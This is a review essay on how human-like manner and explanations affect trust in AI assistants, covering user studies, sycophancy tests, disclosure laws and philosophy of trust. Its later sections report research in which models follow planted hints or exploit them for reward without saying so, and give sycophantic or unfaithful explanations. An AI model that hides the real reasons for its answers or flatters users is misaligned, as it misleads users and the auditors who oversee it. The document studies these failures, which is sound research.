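In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ratings from 1,485 of the Americans in their earlier voice experiment. Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older generations did and rated its answers as less accurate. Adding a voice made the answers seem more accurate by a similar amount at every age, so older adults were no more susceptible to it. The oldest participant was 77 and everyone had used voice technology before, so the results may not apply to an 85-year-old using a smart speaker for the first time. The study collected only ratings and did not test whether older people followed more wrong advice.

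Part of the risk to distressed users comes from the model. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth did the most harm when users were sad, but when Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions, models became more honest and slightly less likely to agree with users. However, medical reasoning got worse in five of the six models they tested. One Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. Someone frightened about a symptom could therefore get a kind reply that doesn't usefully answer their question.

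*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that people who depend emotionally on a chatbot may struggle to tell when to doubt it, especially if they are already vulnerable. It acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that human-likeness makes people more likely to change their beliefs. In one study it cites, people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. The argument is plausible, but none of these experiments compared lonely users with others, or people in a mental health crisis with people who were well.

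### How general is the problem?

A human-like manner often doesn't change trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes several experiments in which human-like features had no effect on trust or affected it only under certain conditions. In one, people trusted human-like explanations no more than other explanations. In another, describing an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice only after the analysis controlled for how competent the adviser seemed. The large null result across six countries is consistent with these findings. If human-like cues leave trust unchanged, they can't create over-trust by raising it, although training a model to be warm could still make it less reliable.

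These experiments leave out the situations that cause the most concern. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes on it and stood to lose almost nothing. People may respond quite differently if they have talked to the same companion every night for a year, or if an assistant with a lifelike face and voice gives them wrong advice about their heart medication. The evidence doesn't show whether over-trust is common in such cases.

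### Saying "I'm not sure"

A good remedy makes people follow fewer wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. The simplest candidate is to have the assistant say when it is uncertain. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an earlier experiment by Kim and other researchers, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The first-person wording, which is more human-like, seemed to work better, so a social cue can sometimes reduce over-reliance.

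Despite the doubts, participants with access to the AI checked other sources less and did worse overall than those without it, as Yazan and colleagues point out.

People may also fail to notice a tentative tone. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and tone made little difference to their reactions. Accuracy affected their reactions much more, but people still missed some errors. For example, 36% agreed that one piece of wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. Participants only said what they would do, and the exchanges differed in more than tone, so this is weaker evidence than Kim's experiment. It still suggests that people overlook a vague "this might be" more easily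 than a plain "I'm not sure".

How much of the user's time this remedy wastes depends on whether the answers the assistant doubts are correct or wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and says it is unsure about 30. If a user spends two minutes checking each of those 30, the checking takes an hour.

| | Doubts placed at random | Doubts that track errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 30 | 6 | 15 |
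| Right answers among the 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Time spent per mistake found | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |

If an assistant expresses doubt at random and the user rejects the doubted answers instead of checking them, the user loses 24 good answers to avoid 6 bad ones. Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer is worse, because it gives users no reason to check one answer before another.

### Admitting possible bias

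An assistant can also explain why its advice might be wrong. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, asked 160 people to estimate the calories in pictures of food with an AI agent's help. For each picture, people chose whether to rely on the agent or make the estimate themselves. Depending on the group, the agent's explanations stressed one of these aspects of integrity:

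- honesty about what it could do and how confident it was
- transparency about how it reached its estimate
- fairness, by telling people about possible biases in its data or algorithms

The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, counted trust as appropriate when a person's belief about the agent matched how well it did the task. They also allowed for inconsistent cases, in which someone relied on the agent despite trusting themselves more, or relied on themselves despite trusting the agent more. The explanations about bias produced appropriate trust more often than the other two kinds, but the honest explanations did more to build reported trust and to restore it after it fell.

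People who heard about possible biases judged the agent more accurately, but a designer who compared only trust ratings would pick the honest explanations. Warnings about bias may also lower users' trust in an assistant that deserves it. They are most useful when they are specific. "My data may be biased" applies equally to every dish, but if an agent says it has seen few pictures of Indian food, a user knows to be careful with its answer about a curry.

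### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who work out their own answer first can compare it with the assistant's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs reduced over-reliance more when they made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first, than when they only gave explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has little incentive to adopt them.

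The children in the biology game also decided first, and nearly all of them challenged the wrong suggestion. But because every child decided first, Liu and colleagues can't show that doing so helped. Participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues also decided first, yet those who could question a language model still abandoned most of their correct answers when the system disagreed. Deciding first evidently isn't enough to protect people from a persuasive explanation.

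This remedy can also lead people to reject good advice, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. Without explanations, the loan participants usually kept a wrong first answer even when the recommendation was right. It's unclear how much of this came from deciding first, because everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice. The extra effort of deciding first makes more sense when choosing a mortgage than when choosing a restaurant.

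### Reminders that the assistant is a machine

Most users of an assistant already know it is software. Participants in the friendliness experiments usually knew this too, so any effect of the friendly manner occurred despite that knowledge. For example, students in Kleinert and colleagues' study grew closer even to a partner they believed was an AI.

Denecke and Gabarron included disclaimers in some of their medical exchanges, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" or a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Their wording varied between exchanges, so the study can't show which kind works best.

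A reminder that the assistant isn't a person gives no information about whether a particular answer is right, so it probably does little to reduce useful trust and can do little to help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is most useful to someone who thinks they are talking to a person, or who has begun to treat an AI companion's affection as real. A person deciding whether to take two medicines together would learn more from a warning that the assistant hasn't checked for interactions.

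### A plainer manner

The remaining option is to make the assistant less friendly. Removing its name or emojis would probably change little, because adding them often has no effect on trust. Changing how the model responds to people is more promising, although it can make the assistant cold.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models for sycophancy, meaning giving way to users or flattering them without good reason, and for whether they responded properly to what users said about their feelings and situation. In the sycophancy test, a program played a user who kept pressing for agreement or praise over ten turns, for example by asking for help with a complaint that accused a colleague without evidence. A language model judged the responses in both tests, which used separate conversations.

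The researchers compared each model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under an instruction to put accuracy first. They also tried a balanced instruction on four models, which asked for firmness about facts and a proportionate amount of warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor response to the person | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: poor response to the person |
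|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 2% |

Putting accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but often produced replies that ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. This could reduce useful trust, because a user who feels dismissed may reject a correct answer or stop asking. The balanced instruction avoided that problem and still cut sycophancy by more than half in these two models. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The test had no human users, so they couldn't measure how much anyone trusted the replies.

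The pressure of a long conversation mattered a great deal: 94% of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. A developer who tests only single questions could therefore miss that an assistant gives in to a user who keeps insisting. Shi and colleagues also favour a tone that depends on the task, so that the assistant can comfort someone about a diagnosis and be direct about the dose.

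### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly responded to human-like assistants with disclosure rules. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI can meet this requirement even if its answers are flattering or inaccurate.

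Other parts of the Act deal more directly with trust. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulation, or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A friendly assistant that gives poor tax advice would rarely fall under this ban. The Act's rules on human oversight also require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions but not most everyday assistants, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

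California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires disclosure. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it's time for a break. For safety, operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from minors. The law doesn't require a companion's advice to be accurate or its expressions of confidence to be justified, and it exempts bots used only for customer service.

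In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of broader rules on human-like interactive services. The draft would require disclosure, including a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to watch for signs of excessive dependence and intervene, and could not make it a design goal to replace users' social contacts or control them psychologically. The draft shows the regulator's approach but not necessarily companies' current obligations, since final rules can differ. These provisions are also aimed at emotional dependence, which is different from believing wrong answers. A user may feel no attachment to an assistant and still follow its medical advice without checking.

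## Can an explanation make an assistant trustworthy?

Haque and colleagues' claim that the right explanations "can make a system trustworthy" could mean three different things:

- Explanations lead people to trust the assistant.
- Explanations give people evidence of whether they should trust it.
- Explanations make the assistant itself more reliable, or make someone answerable for its mistakes.

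Explanations sometimes raise trust, as even empty reasons did for the nutrition app. But the app gave the same advice with or without them, so an assistant that people trust more is not necessarily more trustworthy.

Even good evidence doesn't by itself improve the assistant. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that an AI system doesn't become more accurate because a user can judge it well. At best, the user makes better use of it.

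An example in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this benefit can be large. In it, a credit-scoring model is right only half the time but does better for some groups of people than for others. Suppose it assesses 50 employees and 50 self-employed people, and is right about 45 of the employees and 5 of the self-employed. A loan officer who knows only the overall accuracy does no better by following the model than by tossing a coin. If an explanation reveals the pattern, the officer can follow the model for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and get 90 of the 100 decisions right.

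Jacovi and colleagues would count this as making the AI more trustworthy, because they treat revealing such patterns as something an AI system can do well or badly. That fairly describes the model and the explanation together, but the model still gets only 50 decisions right. If the bank lets it decide without the officer, 50 applicants get the wrong result.

### Can a machine deserve trust?

Some philosophers think machines can't be trustworthy at all. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people is more than relying on them, because it means depending on their goodwill, so they can betray us. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

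Baier was writing about people, but others have since argued that machines have no goodwill or commitments, so we can rely on them but not trust them. According to *Keep Trusting*, Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, also argue that talk of trust in voice assistants is misplaced. If they are right, an explanation can show at most that an assistant is reliable.

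Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, agree that software can't truly betray anyone, but give several reasons to speak of trust anyway. Users can trust an assistant indirectly by trusting the people who designed and tested it, who can betray them. Many users also experience the relationship as one of trust, even when they know the assistant is a machine. Finally, reliance suits things that behave predictably, and assistants often don't. This last reason seems the weakest, since the weather is also unpredictable and can't betray anyone.

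*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position. Some kinds of trust require a trustee with motives or moral standing, but people can also trust a thing by no longer questioning whether it works. Many users trust assistants in this second way, and they can stop questioning too soon.

The dispute matters most when something goes wrong. If an assistant can't betray anyone, the people who built it or chose to use it are responsible for a harmful answer.

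The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. To place trust well, people need evidence that helps them decide whom to trust and for what. In a 2013 talk, she gave the example of a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. The offer is good evidence because it makes the shop vulnerable to the customer. An assistant's explanation rarely provides this kind of evidence, since nobody loses anything if the reasons turn out to be false.

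Manzini and colleagues think users need evidence that both the assistant and its developers are competent and aligned with the users' interests. Users learn little about the developers from an explanation of one answer. For instance, the holiday-booking assistant that favours hotels that pay could truthfully say it picked one because it was near the beach, without mentioning the payment.

They therefore recommend collecting evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. One of their examples is a medical assistant trained on forum posts by people without medical expertise. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe, and a user would learn more from the source of its training data than from its reasons.

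### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good interface and a good model, so the user may often be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse.

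They suggest a test based on this idea:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

The same test can show whether explanations help. Suppose that, without explanations, people rate their trust in a good assistant at 5.0 out of 7 and in a poor one at 4.5. If explanations raise the ratings to 6.0 and 5.5, people trust both assistants more but are no better at telling them apart. If the ratings become 5.2 and 3.0 instead, average trust falls, but it matches the assistants' quality much better.

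Warranted trust can come from an AI's reasoning or from its record. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies, and the second to trusting one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Reasoning helps only users who can follow it and know what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A patient who doesn't know how doctors diagnose a disease gains little from even a clear explanation, and would do better to ask how often the assistant has been right about similar patients.

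### Is it manipulative to explain like a person?

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, set out an argument for designing AI to explain itself as a person would:

1. People trust human behaviour when it is explainable, meaning rational, reasonable and justified.
2. People treat AI systems as though they were human.
3. So people will see an AI system as trustworthy if it gives the kind of explanation a reasonable person would.

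The conclusion is only about how trustworthy the system seems. The second premise is also too strong, since people are less generous and feel less close to artificial partners than to human ones. Still, Dorsch and Moll think the argument explains some experimental results well, including why people respond to examples and statements of confidence, which are common in human explanations.

They object on ethical grounds that the design may work by exploiting a bias towards things that look and talk like us, or by leading users to credit a machine with abilities it lacks. A designer who uses it only to make the system seem more trustworthy is manipulating users' trust. Mitja Kara similarly worries that designers stop asking whether people should trust a system and instead ask how to make them want to.

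Dorsch and Moll propose treating AI systems as "quasi-partners", which contribute to a decision but can't take responsibility for it. Such a system would give its reasons, its confidence, and what would change its recommendation. For example, it might be 90% confident in a treatment but only 40% confident if the patient were pregnant. These details are more useful than a friendly tone, because a doctor can check whether the patient is pregnant. But for the purposes of their argument, Dorsch and Moll too judge explanations by how trustworthy the system seems, and they leave open whether it is ethical to try to make it seem more trustworthy.

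The objection doesn't rule out every human-like feature. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a friendly AI tutor that makes children more willing to work on their calculus without misleading them about its competence. Jacovi and colleagues' test could help distinguish features like this from misleading ones. If children trusted the tutor just as much when it got the calculus wrong, its friendliness would be hiding a problem.

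### Planting a hint

An explanation is good evidence of how a model reached its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's true reasons. Researchers can't directly observe those reasons in a large language model, so they often give the model a reason to choose a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers.

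In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign of honesty. In another experiment, training led models to use hints more often to earn rewards, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

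Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If its answer changes to B, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

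Across 10,276 influenced answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied almost as much between types of hint:

| What the hint mentioned | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
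| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The hints about graders and stolen answer keys make up well over half of the cases, so they raise the overall rate of acknowledgment. Real users seldom mention stolen answer keys, but they often bring up an expert's opinion or something the assistant said earlier. For those two hints together, the models acknowledged the influence only 49% of the time.

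These percentages also depend on how researchers measure acknowledgment. When Young searched for telltale phrases first and used other models to judge the unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the expert's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, possibly because a model can mention the professor and then claim to have worked out the answer independently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's reasons are faithful in general.

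Many users read only the final answer, which may leave out even factors mentioned in the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 32.4% they appeared in both. The method is crude because the search words included "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily occur by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The models were told to select one answer, so some replies may also have been too short to contain reasons.

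The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models given ordinary questions sometimes had consistent biases that their reasoning didn't mention, or took clearly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful but had the same problems.

But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider a fact that favours B, and the model chooses B because of that fact. If its reasoning correctly reports the fact but never mentions the professor, the explanation is incomplete but still gives a real reason for the answer.

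### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because researchers have nothing to examine when a model ignores every hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other language models then predicted its decision about a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

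(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the explanation removes 30% of their errors, and the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations were informative, but observers still made most of their original errors.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave observers explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer, and these were about 90% as helpful as the model's own. The model's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

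Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight on and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation gave readers no reason to think that the victims' sex mattered.

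Other 2026 studies test explanations by changing the input or comparing answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose a change to the input that would reverse their decision. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This can't continue for long, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Young found no clear link between size and faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some families of open models. Larger models may explain themselves better up to a point, but users can't assume that the largest model is the most faithful.

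*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports on 71 pairs of responses in which a model changed its answer. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. This could mean that models give much the same reasons for opposite answers. But two texts about one question share most of their content, and a similarity score may barely change when a single word, such as "not", reverses the argument.

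Training can make explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed their answer. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late could change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The explanation should then mention the secrecy.

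They scored the models by the correlation between whether the insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every insertion scores zero, although it would get a perfect score on an ordinary hint test. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.66. If half of the insertions mattered, a model could score 0.66 by mentioning 83% of those that did and 17% of those that didn't. Training on random words carried over partly to remarks about the user's opinion in one model but not in the other, so a developer who has trained a model to disclose one kind of influence can't assume that it will disclose other kinds.

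### Convincing reasons that a user can't check

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. If it gives a convincing explanation with 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the chance that a convincingly explained answer is right is:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%

If right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a convincing explanation, the chance that an answer is right stays at 80% even when its explanation is convincing. Kim and colleagues' experiment came close to this case, since people found ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers as convincing as those for right ones. A user who becomes more confident after reading such an explanation is worse off than one who never saw it.

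An unfaithful explanation can also misdirect people. Imagine a hiring model rejects an applicant because of an employment gap, but the explanation she receives is that she lacks a certificate. She spends six months earning it, applies again and is rejected again. Without an explanation, she would at least have known that she needed to ask for the reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that when the stakes are high, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation.

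The employer could have caught this mistake by adding the certificate to her application and running the model again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes the same kind of test. In one example, a Llama model's stated reason for ruling out an option was that the option's profile didn't mention a director's death. The test is to add the missing fact and run the model again. A control run adds an unrelated sentence of similar length instead, to check whether any extra text would change the choice. Someone with access to the model can do this in minutes, but a rejected applicant usually can't.

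Unfaithful reasons can still be useful to people who can check them. For example, the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how the model found it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for a person to assess. A model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also write that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to contradict their suggestion, but the two are compatible if the doctor checks the evidence against the patient's records and doesn't treat the list as an account of how the model works. A patient reading the same list at home may have no way to check it.

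### Correcting mistakes and answering for them

An explanation makes an assistant more reliable only if someone acts on it. Discovering that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" didn't improve the classifier. A developer would still have to remove such words from the training data, retrain the classifier and test it on new messages. To show that it had improved, the developer would need a lower error rate on those messages rather than a better explanation.

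Explanations can also help people challenge a decision. A counterfactual explanation can guide an applicant after a refusal, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) note, but meeting the model's criteria is different from contesting its decision. Suppose the bank's records still list a debt that the applicant has repaid. If the explanation correctly names the debt, she can send proof of payment, but this helps only if someone at the bank reads it and has the power to reverse the decision. Even then, only her case would be corrected, and to make the system more reliable, the bank would also have to find out why its records were wrong and fix them for other customers.

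Holding someone to account requires a record that outsiders can trust. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that auditors, regulators and the people affected could use a model's explanations after it has made a decision, although they don't think explanations are enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions alone. An auditor who relies on unfaithful explanations may clear a model that discriminates. Cheah and colleagues call such explanations "a fabricated paper trail". The auditor would be safer comparing the model's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or age.

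A company can also take responsibility for its assistant's mistakes without explaining them. A bank could promise to compensate any customer who loses money by following its assistant's advice, much as O'Neill's shop takes back the socks. The bank would then have a financial reason to reduce errors, and customers would have some protection even if nobody could explain why the assistant gave a particular answer.
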